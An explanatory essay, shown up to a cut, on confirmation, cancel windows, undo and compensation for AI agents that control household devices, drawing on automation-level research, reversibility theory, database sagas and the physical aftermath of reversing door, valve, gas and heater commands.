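# Undo, Delay and Cancellation in Place of Asking First, and Their Limits for Physical Actions

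## Asking first or allowing cancellation: the patterns explained

Software that acts on a person's behalf can ask for permission first, or it can act and let the person stop or reverse the action. An "Are you sure?" dialog box is an example of asking first. The undo command in a word processor makes the question unnecessary, because one keystroke restores a deleted sentence. Makers of AI agents now face the same choice. An agent here is software, usually built around a language model, that issues commands for a person. Some of those commands go to door locks, water valves and heaters, and reversing such a command does not always undo its effects. For example, turning off a heater does not recover the gas it has already burned.

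### One command, four ways

Suppose an agent looks after a house in winter. At two in the morning the temperature in a back room drops, and the agent issues the command "turn on the heater". The system's designer has four common ways to involve the owner.

Under *confirmation*, the agent sends a question to the owner's phone, and the heater stays off until the owner says yes. Under *delayed execution*, the system accepts the command, announces that the heater is about to start, and waits for a set time, say two minutes. During this *cancel window*, which some studies call a veto window, the owner can stop the heater from starting. An *undo window* comes after the action. The heater starts at once, and for perhaps ten minutes the phone shows a button that turns it off and restores the old thermostat setting. With *notification afterwards*, the heater also starts at once, but the owner only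 gets a message saying so. The owner can still walk over and turn the heater off, but has to remember the earlier settings.

If the owner is asleep or on a plane, the room stays cold under confirmation. Under the other three patterns, the heater runs until the thermostat or a person stops it. The *default on silence* is what happens if the person does not respond. Under confirmation, the system does nothing, while under a cancel window it goes ahead with the action. With an undo window or a notification, the system has already acted, and the action stays in effect.

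Doing nothing is not always the safe default. If the owner sleeps through the agent's question on a cold night, and the back room has a water pipe in it, leaving the heater off may cause the pipe to burst. The owner would have preferred the agent to go ahead. But if somebody has left a blanket over the heater, the owner would want it left off. A designer choosing a default therefore has to judge which mistake is worse when nobody is watching, and the answer can differ between rooms in the same house.

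Cancel windows and undo windows share a default, but they differ when the owner is awake and reacts. An owner who presses the button ninety seconds into a cancel window prevents the whole action. Ninety seconds into an undo window, the heater has already been on for ninety seconds, next to whatever stood in front of it, and the button can only perform a *reversal*, which restores the settings to what they were. This hardly matters for text on a screen, but it may matter a good deal for a heater, because of the *residual effect*, which is whatever remains in the world after the device is back where it started. Some actions also allow only *compensation*, a second action that offsets the first as a refund offsets a payment.

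The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to which pattern a product uses. A box that reads "Turn on the heater?" and proceeds when its timer reaches zero is a cancel window, although it looks like confirmation. Leaving the box unanswered shows which pattern it uses, because the heater will turn on only if the box is a cancel window.

Sleep is also only one reason an objection may not arrive. The phone's battery may be flat, or the owner may press "cancel" in a lift with no signal. The system cannot distinguish a lost objection from an owner who has none. A cancel window therefore needs a working connection to prevent an unwanted action, whereas under confirmation the heater stays off if the connection fails.

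### Levels 5, 6 and 7

Automation researchers had terms for most of this long before household agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts on its own, ignoring the human. Three of the four treatments of the heater match middle levels. The table uses the condensed wording that most later papers repeat, as it appears in Cummings and Mitchell, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, an experiment on drone operators.

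| Level | Wording: the computer ... | Pattern | The sleeping owner's heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Confirmation | Stays off |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Cancel window | Starts when the time runs out |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" | Notification afterwards | Is already on |

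Cummings and Mitchell also give this field's names for the first two rows. Level 5 is *management by consent*, where the machine acts only on approval, and level 6 is *management by exception*, where it acts unless somebody vetoes the action.

The condensed wording of the scale changed the meaning of level 6. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 report, where the scale fills a three-page table with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does. At level 6 in that table, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the later version gives only "a restricted time", which is close to the opposite. A two-minute countdown on a sleeping owner's phone qualifies as level 6 under the newer wording, but under the older one it would be closer to level 7 with the message sent early, because the owner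 has no real chance to stop the heater. Anyone who reads that a product "offers a veto" needs to know which of the two it offers, and the length of the window alone doesn't settle that, since even thirty seconds is plenty for a person with the phone in hand.

The 1978 table breaks each level into functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that it has no function for stopping an action, although level 6 plainly needs one. It has none for reversing an action either, which explains why the undo window has no row above. The closest fit is level 7 with the ability to reverse the action added. That is a large addition because it concerns the state of the world after the action, while the scale covers only who decides and who knows.

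Sheridan and Verplank also meant the scale to apply to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues point out, but later researchers applied it to whole systems. The narrower reading is the useful one for agents. An agent told to have the house warm by six may read a thermometer without telling anyone, start a heater after a countdown, and ask before it unlocks the door for a repairman. Calling that agent "level 6" would describe only how it starts the heater.

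Other critics think the scale misleads even as a summary. Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calls it "mind-limiting" because its single dimension implies that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes treating the two as separate quantities that a designer can raise together. A well-made cancel window arguably attempts this, since the machine does all the work and the person can still cancel, though in practice that depends on the person being there. Sheridan, in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, describes the scale as a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and says it was never intended as guidance for design. It names the options but gives no reason to prefer level 5 to level 6 for a heater.

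### From undo to Undo Send

Undo is older than the personal computer. Around 1970, the computer scientist Warren Teitelman built it into the Lisp programming environment that became Interlisp. The system recorded each command and the information needed to reverse its changes, so programmers could see a command's result before deciding whether to keep it.

The case for using undo *in place of* a question came later, from people annoyed by dialog boxes. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, a March 2005 column for software developers, Platt asked readers whether they had ever clicked "No" in a confirmation box and felt relieved. Platt had not, and had never seen anyone else do it. The explanation was overuse. When a box warns about every command, users ignore it even when the danger is real.

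Two years later, the interface designer Aza Raskin published *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* in the web magazine A List Apart, making an argument that designers still repeat. People who close a document and click "Okay" many times a day learn the two movements as one gesture, so they click before thinking about the question. Raskin attributes this to habit, not carelessness. Habits save people from thinking about trivial steps, but nobody can switch them off for the one occasion that matters.

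Raskin then considers two repairs. The designer could make the warning louder, with a flashing screen and an unpleasant noise, but people would only hurry to get rid of it by clicking "Okay". Or the designer could make the warning impossible to answer by habit, as the game Guild Wars did by making players type a character's name before deleting the character. Raskin objects that the typing takes up the player's attention, so the player thinks about spelling instead of whether to delete. If neither repair works, the designer should drop the warning, carry out the command, and make it easy to undo. The model is Gmail, which shows an "Undo" link straight after a deletion and then keeps the message in the trash in case the user has regrets later.

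The article contains no measurements, though an experiment could test its claim about how the Guild Wars method affects attention. Platt and Raskin also disagree about whether infrequent confirmation works, which matters for machines that act rarely. If overuse is what ruins confirmation, a system that asked once a month might still get a considered answer. Raskin thinks occasional, unfamiliar questions fail too, though the article concedes that two of its three complaints about them, annoyance and slowness, hardly apply to something as infrequent as deleting a game character.

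A more basic limit is that the examples all concern information that the program holds and can keep a copy of. Raskin argues that a warning is worse than a good undo, but sometimes there is no undo. One reader replied with a story about a phone that had deleted a contact with no warning and no undo, and concluded that "even a warning is better than nothing at all". Physical actions often can't be undone either, which leaves the designer to choose between a warning, which is a poor safeguard, and no safeguard.

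Designers first met this limit with email. Mozilla's *UndoNotConfirmation*, an entry in a collection of design patterns, tells developers to carry out a command without asking and to provide an easy undo. It also lists cases where this advice fails, including sending an email or anything else across a network to other people. The only remedy it offers is a hidden delay between the user clicking "send" and the email going out, and it warns that this has the problems of any interface that imposes a time limit.

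Gmail adopted that remedy. Leggett (2009) announced Undo Send as an experimental feature that March, in *New in Labs*. Leggett, a designer at Google, had sent a message to the wrong Larry and reasoned that five seconds would be enough to catch most such mistakes. According to the announcement, the feature "can't pull back an email that's already gone" and only holds the message for five seconds. Google made it a regular setting in 2015 (*Undo Send for Gmail on the web*), switched off at first for anyone who had not used the experimental version. Users can now choose a period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*.

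Despite its name, Gmail's Undo Send is a cancel window. The screen reads "Message sent", but Google holds the message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. The Undo button then disappears, because Google can't recall a message once it has gone out. The recipient of a cancelled message never learns that it existed. This is better than a true undo, which couldn't make someone forget a message they had already read.

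The pretence is deliberate, and some designers recommend it in general. *Always Provide an Undo*, a guideline for applications on the elementary desktop system, describes undo as a "buffer time" before the action, during which the application should look as if it had already acted. This works for email because the sender cannot see the recipient's inbox. But if a phone shows "Door unlocked" during a hidden thirty-second delay, a visitor who tries the handle will find the door still locked, and an app that shows "Valve closed" while water is still flowing could cause harm. An app that delays a physical action to allow cancellation therefore has to show that the action has not happened yet.

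Both designs also carry out the action by default if the user does not respond. Leggett promises that Gmail will still send the message if the browser crashes during the five seconds, and elementary requires the application to carry out the action if the user closes the window. This is surely right for email, since the person did click "send" and would be dismayed if a crash stopped the message. Applied to the heater, the same rule would treat a phone failure as consent, even though the owner might be trying to object at that moment. The person who can cancel an email has also just issued the command and is looking at the screen, which is not the case when an agent issues the command at two in the morning.

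### A cancel window that lasts for days

The delay can be much longer than thirty seconds. Cloud companies store encryption keys for their customers, and deleting a key makes all the data encrypted with it permanently unreadable, unless another copy of the key exists. Amazon's Key Management Service therefore requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, 30 by default, during which the customer can cancel the deletion. If nobody cancels, the deletion goes ahead, as sending does in Gmail, but even the shortest wait is long enough to cover a night's sleep, a weekend and most phone failures.

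Unlike a plain countdown, the service also disables the key as soon as the waiting period begins. Any program that still depends on the key starts to fail, which alerts people who may not have seen the notice while an administrator can still cancel the deletion and enable the key again.

Little of this applies to a heater. A cancellation window can last only as long as the action can wait. A deletion can wait a month with almost no loss, but heat that arrives a week late is useless. An unlocked door also has no obvious trial version. Some physical actions can be divided in a similar way. For example, an agent could shut a garden valve at once, which is easy to reverse, and wait a week before draining the pipes. But the designer has to find the division case by case.

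### Why the question has returned with agents

A Gmail user sends one message and watches one countdown, but an agent can turn a single request into dozens of commands, and it can do so all day. If an agent issues 120 commands an hour and a person needs ten seconds to read and judge each one, confirming every command takes the person twenty minutes of each hour. At 360 commands an hour, it takes the whole hour.

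A cancel window does not reduce that reading. The average number of windows open at any moment equals the rate of commands multiplied by the length of the window, so 120 commands an hour with thirty seconds each make one open window on average, and 360 make three. A person who wants to catch every mistake must read just as much as under confirmation, and now to a deadline. If they fall behind, the agent's work goes through unread. Under confirmation, the work waits, or else the person starts to approve without reading, which is the behaviour at issue in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

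Cummings and Mitchell set up a situation of this kind well before language models. Twelve people, divided equally among four levels of automation, supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it in a box that appeared up to thirty seconds beforehand. These operators had more time to look around and scored best on questions about what was happening. Yet they destroyed more wrong targets than operators at the two middle levels, typically by letting the computer fire at a target that a message had removed from the list. With three people per level, the difference was not statistically significant. Operators at the lowest level, who had only a text table of the schedule to help them, also made more of these errors than the middle groups, so the veto box cannot be the only cause. Cummings and Mitchell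 nonetheless doubted that management by exception is acceptable where a wrong action is as serious as a wrong weapon release, and thought it better suited to tasks such as reconnaissance.

Current advice to designers of agents is to sort actions by how hard they are to undo. Yocco's *Designing For Agentic AI* (February 2026) describes a dial that lets users set how freely the agent acts on each type of task, from only making suggestions, to acting with confirmation, to acting and notifying the user afterwards. Yocco also recommends a log of everything the agent has done, with an undo button wherever undo is possible. If an action can be undone only for a limited time, as with a booking that becomes non-refundable, the screen should show how long the user has left. Yocco insists that the agent show its plan and get the user's approval before any irreversible action, any payment, and any significant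 change that the user cannot easily undo.

Yocco also proposes that users should accept more than 85 per cent of plans without edits, and that a task should lose its automation if users undo its actions more than 5 per cent of the time. Yocco presents these as benchmarks to adjust and gives no data to support them. A high acceptance rate can come from a good agent, or from a bad one whose users have the habit Raskin describes. Another of Yocco's measures, which hides the preview and asks people ten seconds later what the plan was, can help to distinguish the two cases. A low undo rate is even weaker evidence of a good agent, because an owner who slept through the undo window counts as satisfied.

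Read literally, the demand for a preview covers many physical commands. It applies to running the heater, since nobody can undo heat, and to most of what an agent does with a valve or a lock. An agent that followed it strictly would have to go back to asking the user first, even at two in the morning.

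## What it takes to reverse an action

Before designers can sort actions by how hard they are to undo, they need a test for whether an action can be undone. Researchers in automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions, have a precise test. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it. Database engineers had worked on much of the same problem earlier, because they had to decide what a computer should do when a job fails halfway.

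### A way back to the starting state

The definition appears in symbols in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021). STRIPS is a notation that describes a situation as a set of facts, such as "the door is locked". Let s be the facts before an action a, let a[s] be the facts afterwards, and let π be a sequence of further actions. Then π reverses a if the agent can carry out π in a[s] and

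π[a[s]] = s.

The action is *uniformly* reversible if one fixed π works from every state under consideration in which the action is possible.

An "unlock" command that works only on a locked door is uniformly reversible, because "lock" always undoes it. "Set the thermostat to 21 degrees" is reversible, but not uniformly, because the command that undoes it is different if the thermostat was at 16 than if it was at 18. An undo button for the thermostat therefore has to store the old setting.

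Whether an action is reversible also depends on which facts the designer lists to describe the state. If the list for a gas heater includes only its switch and its setting, turning it on is reversible. If the list also includes the amount of gas in the tank, no sequence of heater commands can restore the original state. Both lists are accurate, so calling an action reversible means little without specifying which facts are listed.

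The definition so far assumes that each action has one certain result. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, drop that assumption and account for the cost of undoing an action. They call an action weakly reversible if, after each possible outcome, some course of events leads back to the state before the action. It is strongly reversible if the agent has a policy that is sure to return to that state eventually. An action is reversible within a budget k if returning costs at most k. For weak reversibility, k has to cover only the cheapest route back from each outcome, but for strong reversibility it has to cover the worst route.

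Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent for which every step costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart can succeed, or it can fail because the product has just sold out. The agent can undo either outcome in one step (removing the item or searching again), so the action is strongly reversible within a budget of 1. If the agent places the order and wants to get back to a cart containing the item before it ships, it must cancel, search and add the item again, at a total cost of 3. After the item ships, the agent must return it instead of canceling, which raises the total to 12. Both totals assume that adding the item works the first time. It can fail any number of times, and each failure sends the agent back to searching, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before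 taking an action like placing the order.

Placing the order still counts as strongly reversible in the plain sense because of a standard assumption called fairness, which says that if the agent keeps trying an action forever, each possible outcome keeps occurring. Under this assumption, a sold-out product in the shop always comes back eventually. In practice the product may be discontinued, so the budget is the safer guide.

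### Four classes of agent action

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply reversibility to agents built on language models. They consider a user who changes their mind while the agent is still working, and sort the agent's actions by what it would take to reverse them.

| Class | Condition | Example | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the world as it was | Reading a file | None |
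| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, then deleting it | That of the inverse, typically small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a second action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction | Always above zero |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

Their formula for an inverse action a⁻¹ is

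exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id.

Here exec(a) is the effect of carrying out a on the world, the small circle means "after", and id is the operation that changes nothing. Read from right to left, the equation means that doing a and then its inverse changes nothing. The order matters because deleting a file is an inverse of creating it, but creating a file is an inverse of deleting one only if somebody kept the contents.

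The formula for the first class, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), is less successful. It means that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. That is true of reading a file, but also of closing a valve, where the first "close" shuts off the water and the second changes nothing. A developer who sorted commands by this formula would put closing the valve among the actions that never need undoing, so the verbal condition in the table is the one to use.

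The third class depends on judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. A correction may be enough if an email gave the wrong room for a meeting, but not if it revealed a secret.

Zhai and colleagues use these classes to derive their main result, that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planner can avoid the cost of compensating. The proof is only a few lines long because each case follows from the definition of its class, so the difficulty lies entirely in assigning actions to the right classes. If a developer classifies "unlock the door" as reversible because a "lock" command exists, the theorem will predict a small cost even if someone came in while the door was unlocked.

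Their experiments used the classes to decide how much work to keep when a user changed a request. Agents worked through simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as arranging a trip. Right after an agent took its first compensable or irreversible action, the user sent a revision that contradicted that action. The proposed method finds the earliest such action that conflicts with the revision, keeps everything before it, compensates from that point on, and plans again. With the model DeepSeek-V3, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, as judged by another language model. An agent that cancelled everything and started again scored 3.17, which was within the margin of error, but it discarded 11.4 finished steps per run, compared with 0.8 for the proposed method. An agent that knew the revised request from the start scored 3.79.

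The method also saved steps with the other two models tested, but the quality didn't carry over. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it scored 2.07, no better than the 2.08 of an agent that ignored the revision. Knowing which steps to undo doesn't help an agent much if it can't plan sensibly from the half-restored situation.

### A trip with a flight, a hotel and an email

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear, and a common way to guarantee this is to lock the affected records until the group is complete. Locking works for a bank transfer that takes a second, but Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, showed how it fails for a travel agent, who deals with airlines, car rental firms and hotels over days or weeks. Each booking is final for the company that accepts it, so if the customer cancels, the agent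 cannot erase the booking and can only make another transaction that offsets it.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) turned this into a general scheme. A saga is a long task written as a sequence of short transactions, and other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run "to amend a partial execution". *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the scheme to teams of language-model agents. In its notation, the steps are T₁, T₂, ..., Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁.

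Take an agent that arranges a trip in four steps:

- T₁: book a flight
- T₂: reserve a hotel room
- T₃: email the itinerary to a friend who will meet the traveller at the airport
- T₄: rent a car

T₄ fails because no car is available. The trip is pointless without one, so the agent runs C₃, C₂ and C₁. First it emails the friend again to say the trip is off. Then it cancels the room, which costs nothing because the free cancellation period hasn't ended. Finally it cancels the flight, and the airline keeps a fee of, say, $60.

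The hotel booking comes closest to having an inverse, since cancelling it removes the reservation and nobody has paid anything. The flight booking lacks one only because the airline's terms don't allow a full refund. The email has no inverse, because no later command can change the fact that the friend read it, and the friend may already have swapped a shift at work. Chang and Geng say that a compensated saga returns to the original state. The weaker 1987 wording fits this trip better, since the traveller has lost $60 and the friend is working on Sunday.

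Much of the damage here comes from the order of the steps. If the agent rents the car third and sends the email last, failing to find a car costs the traveller $60 and doesn't involve the friend. Zhai and colleagues likewise recommend putting off irreversible steps. This protects only against failures within the task, not against later events such as the traveller falling ill a week later.

It is also safer to compensate for the last step first, because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, a hotel might offer a cheap rate only to people with a flight booking. The pseudocode in *Revisable by Design* goes through the actions from earliest to latest, which could go wrong in such a case.

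Compensation can itself fail partway. Gray therefore has the system log the name and details of each step's compensating transaction as the step completes. If all else fails, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray also requires that undoing be idempotent, meaning safe to repeat, because a system that crashes during an undo cannot tell how far it got. Sending "set the thermostat to 16" twice does no harm, but sending a $60 refund twice costs somebody $60, unless each refund carries a number that lets the system discard the duplicate.

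### Holding the output until the system is sure

Gray sorted actions into three categories. *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. *Protected* actions, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone if the transaction fails. *Real* actions, like the email, cannot be undone once they have happened. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. The system logs a real action and waits to carry it out until the transaction commits, after which the transaction can no longer fail.

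Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers face the same difficulty, which they call the *output commit problem*. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe systems that periodically save their state and, after a crash, restart from the last saved copy. Suppose a cash machine's computer saves its state at noon, pays out $100 at 12:01 and crashes at 12:02. It restarts from the noon copy, which has no record of the withdrawal, but the customer has the money. Similarly, a printer cannot take back a character it has printed. Before such a system sends any output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, for instance by first writing the withdrawal to storage that survives a crash. This precaution delays every output.

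A system that may still reverse a decision has to delay any external effects until the decision is final. The cash machine does this by waiting until the write to storage is complete, after which it is safe to pay out the money. A cancel window is weaker because it ends after a set time, whether or not anything has confirmed that the action is safe to carry out.

Zhai and colleagues separate an agent's knowledge from the state of the world, and they note that a developer can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting the conversation short. But if the cut falls before the agent unlocked a door, the agent has no record of unlocking it, just as the cash machine's restarted computer has no record of the $100. Their method avoids this by giving the planner a description of the current state of the world along with the shortened conversation. The agent then knows about the door only what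 that description includes.

### The record, the device and the world

An owner who presses "undo" ninety seconds after an agent turns on a heater might expect three things to go back to how they were. The first is the *record*, meaning what the app displays and the agent's log contains. The second is the *device's setting*, here the switch and the thermostat. The third is the *state of the world*, here the temperature of the room, the gas in the tank, and the condition of whatever stood in front of the heater. In the planning definition, each corresponds to a different choice of which facts to include in s.

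Gray defined the state of a system as "records and devices with changeable values", which leaves out the physical effects of those devices. For a bank, that definition is nearly enough, because a balance consists of its record. With a heater, the record can be reversed without the device, and the device without its effects. The app may return to "Off" even though the command never reached the heater, leaving the owner with a wrong record and no reason to worry. Even if the heater does switch off, that doesn't repair a blanket it has already scorched.

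Sometimes a record should not be restored to its earlier state. *Jim Gray at IBM*, a memoir by his colleague Lindsay, illustrates real actions with a fired missile, for which the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Though meant as a joke, the debit is correct, because the stock list has to show one missile fewer. Restoring the old number would make the list false without bringing back the missile. Gray points out that accountants worked this way long before computers, correcting an old entry by adding a new one and never altering the books.

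A system can at least avoid confusing the layers. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. TaskVM displays the value the user wants beside the value last observed on the screen, and it treats a change as done only after a separate checker has looked at a fresh screenshot. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse every step, so the rollback dialog lists the steps it can restore and marks those it can't. In trials where restoring was possible in principle, TaskVM succeeded in 4 of 6, while two simpler agents with no restore command succeeded in none of their 8. A screenshot can show only what the application has recorded. The checker would need a sensor on the heater to find out whether it is off, and a camera to find out about the blanket.

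### When somebody else has acted in the meantime

The simplest undo stores the old value and puts it back. This is safe only if nobody has changed the value since the action being undone. Suppose the agent raises the thermostat from 16 to 21 degrees at 2:00. At 2:05, the owner's partner finds the room stuffy and sets it to 19. At 2:08, the owner presses "undo", and the thermostat goes back to 16. The owner meant to reverse the agent's change but has overwritten the partner's setting, perhaps without knowing about it.

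This breaks Gray's rule that if one transaction changes something, a second changes it again, and the first then aborts, the second change should survive. For sums, logging the difference instead of the old value achieves this. If an account holds $100 and two transactions add $50 and then $20, the balance is $170. Undoing the first by subtracting $50 leaves the correct $120, whereas restoring the old value of $100 would erase the second deposit. Gray added that nobody knew how far this method would generalize. It already fails for the thermostat, because the partner chose a temperature, not a change in temperature. Subtracting the agent's five degrees from the partner's 19 gives 14, which nobody asked for.

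Ordinary databases hide unfinished changes from everyone else, so nobody can act on a change that is later reversed. Sagas give up that protection so that other work can go on between their steps. Changes in a house don't have it either, because nobody can hide a warm room from the people in it. In the trip example, the friend who read the itinerary may have bought a train ticket to the airport, and reversing the email's effects would now mean reversing that purchase too. The same chain reaction occurs in fault-tolerant computing, where rolling back one process forces every process that received its messages to roll back as well. In the extreme case, which Elnozahy and colleagues call the domino effect, the whole computation returns to its beginning. Friends and railways won't roll back the way computers can.

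The remaining option is for the system to notice the later change and ask the user. Yang and colleagues' TaskVM marks such a value as a conflict and leaves the user to settle it. The thermostat's undo button would have to show that someone has since chosen 19 degrees and offer to leave it there. This brings back the question undo was meant to avoid, but only when two people disagree.

### Inside the system and at its edge

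In an interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray explained that a word processor can offer almost unlimited undo because it keeps a journal of every change, including the old values. A hole drilled in metal has no such journal. Gray's 1981 paper illustrates the point with the Greek legend of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on the way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out after killing the Minotaur. The string served as a log that let him reverse his walk, but it could not reverse the Minotaur's death.

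Undo works inside a system that stores its own past states and controls who else can change them. Once a command leaves that system, as a message in someone's inbox or current in a motor, the stored states no longer help. Compensation may soften the consequences, but only a delay before the command leaves can prevent them. Engineers can sometimes add this delay, as Gmail does before sending messages and Amazon does before deleting encryption keys. Similarly, a command to turn on a heater with a two-minute cancel window is only a log entry for those two minutes, and anyone with access can delete it with no lasting effect. Whether the delay is worth a colder room depends on how likely someone is to discover a reason to cancel in that time and be able to do so.

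## Doors, valves and heaters: what reversal leaves behind

The harm a physical command does before someone reverses it depends on the device. An open valve does about the same amount of harm every minute, whereas an unlocked door does none until someone walks through it. Some heaters can run for hours under a blanket without igniting it, while others can set fire to cloth in half a minute. The reversing command can also do damage, and with gas it is sometimes more dangerous than the original command.

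### A door unlocked for ninety seconds

Suppose an agent unlocks the front door by mistake, and the owner notices after ninety seconds and locks it again. Usually nobody has come in, and relocking the door fully undoes the mistake. If somebody has come in, relocking it leaves that person inside.

The length of the exposure changes the chance of an intrusion but not how bad it is. If people who would walk in try the door r times an hour on average, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in t hours is

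1 − e^(−rt).

At an invented rate of one attempt per thousand hours, the chance of an attempt is about 1 in 6,000 over ten minutes and 1 in 40,000 over ninety seconds, so a quick undo is worth having on these figures.

However, the formula holds only if attempts to enter are unrelated to the unlocking, and an agent often unlocks a door because somebody asked it to. If a stranger posing as the plumber sent the request, that stranger is probably standing outside, and leaving the door unlocked for even five seconds is too long.

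After the owner relocks the door, the app shows "Locked" whether or not anyone came in. A sensor on the door frame would show whether the door had opened while it was unlocked. If it had, the owner should phone someone rather than press "undo".

Relocking a door can also cause harm. It may shut out someone who has taken out the rubbish on a freezing night. If the lock needs a key on the inside, relocking can trap people during a fire. The bolt may also extend while the door is ajar, so the lock's status shows "Locked" when the door is still open.

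### Water that keeps running

Closing a valve stops the flow but doesn't remove the water already on the floor. A tap or a burst hose might deliver 12 litres a minute, which in ten minutes is enough to cover a 12-square-metre kitchen floor to a depth of one centimetre. The owner would have 18 litres to mop up if the valve was closed after ninety seconds, and 5,760 if it stayed open during eight hours of sleep.

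Damage may not increase in proportion to the amount of water released. If the water runs into an empty 150-litre bath with the plug in and no overflow drain, none reaches the floor for the first twelve and a half minutes, but every litre after that does. If the same command waters a lawn, an extra ten minutes hardly matters. A designer therefore needs to know where the pipe leads, and cannot learn this from the valve's own data.

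Closing the valve can do harm if it happens too fast. Moving water has momentum, and stopping it suddenly sends a pressure wave back along the pipe, an effect called water hammer. The rise in pressure is

Δp = ρ × a × Δv,

where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the wave and Δv is the change in the water's speed. In a common 15-millimetre copper pipe, 12 litres a minute moves at about 1.4 metres a second, and the wave travels at roughly 1,300. The surge is then 1,000 × 1,300 × 1.4, or 1.8 million pascals. That is about 18 bar, in a system that normally runs at perhaps 3.

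The formula applies only if the valve closes before the wave can travel to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes about 0.03 seconds for 20 metres of pipe. A motorised valve that takes five seconds to close is a better undo here than a faster one, because it avoids nearly all of the surge and lets through at most one more litre.

### Gas: five hours, fifteen minutes or five

Methane, the main component of natural gas, burns in air only when it makes up between about 5 and 15 per cent of the mixture. Below the lower explosive limit of about 5 per cent, a spark won't ignite it. An open gas valve can therefore seem harmless for a long time and then become deadly within minutes.

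In an unventilated kitchen of 30 cubic metres, where the gas mixes evenly with the air, the five per cent limit is 1.5 cubic metres of gas. An unlit burner that releases 0.3 cubic metres an hour would take about five hours to reach it, while an open pipe that releases 6 cubic metres an hour would take fifteen minutes.

Real kitchens have draughts. If 30 cubic metres of fresh air enter every hour, the gas from the unlit burner levels off at 0.3 ÷ 30.3, or about 1 per cent, and never becomes explosive. Gas from the open pipe rises towards 6 ÷ 36, or 17 per cent, and passes 5 per cent after about eighteen minutes, only three minutes later than it would without the draught.

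Experiments in a real house gave broadly similar results. For *HyHouse*, a study for the UK government, Crowther, Orr and colleagues (2015) released gas inside a two-storey farmhouse for two hours or more at a time, making the building more airtight between rounds. They expressed the release rates as the heat the gas would give if burned. Natural gas released into the kitchen at 16 kilowatts, about five times the flow of the unlit burner, never reached the explosive limit, even when the house was most tightly sealed. At 64 kilowatts, close to the flow of the open pipe, it peaked at around 7 per cent in the sealed house. At half that rate, the gas in the cupboard under the stairs reached about 10 per cent within fifteen minutes, close to the most explosive mixture.

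Methane is lighter than air, so it does not mix evenly through a room. In *Gas Build-Up in a Domestic Property following Releases of Methane/Hydrogen Mixtures*, Lowesmith, Hankinson and colleagues released methane in a room of about 21 cubic metres with vents on two sides. The gas escaped halfway up the wall at 4.5 cubic metres an hour and collected under the ceiling, in a layer that began 1.4 metres above the floor and contained 8.8 per cent methane. The air below contained almost none. The average over the whole room was only about 3.4 per cent, so a designer who assumed even mixing would have judged the room safe when the layer under the ceiling was explosive.

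If the gas in the 30-cubic-metre kitchen stayed in the top third, the times would fall to an hour and forty minutes for the burner and five minutes for the pipe. It is safer to design for five minutes.

Closing the valve stops the flow, but the gas already in the room stays explosive until it disperses. When Lowesmith and colleagues shut off their supply, the lower part of the layer cleared quickly, while high concentrations lingered near the ceiling. Any spark during that time can ignite the gas. Crowther and colleagues give the example of a light switch, and banned mobile phones and all electrical equipment from the farmhouse during tests. An agent that closed the valve and then switched on the extractor fan, or the hall lights so that people could find their way out, might cause an explosion. People have to do most of the useful follow-up themselves. The Hawaii Department of Human Services'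 *Utility Shut-off and Safety* advises them to open a window, get everyone out quickly, and phone the gas company from a neighbour's home.

### Which heater, and what is in front of it

"Turn on the heater" can be a fairly safe command or a very dangerous one, depending on how the heater works. Butturini and Ngo (2005), in *Flux Mapping of Radiant Electric Heaters*, explain that a heater which warms the air cannot make an object hotter than that air, typically 100 to 200 °C. Paper ignites at 233 °C and wool at 590 °C. A radiant heater has a glowing element at 650 °C or more, and it heats whatever it faces directly. The heat reaching each square metre is

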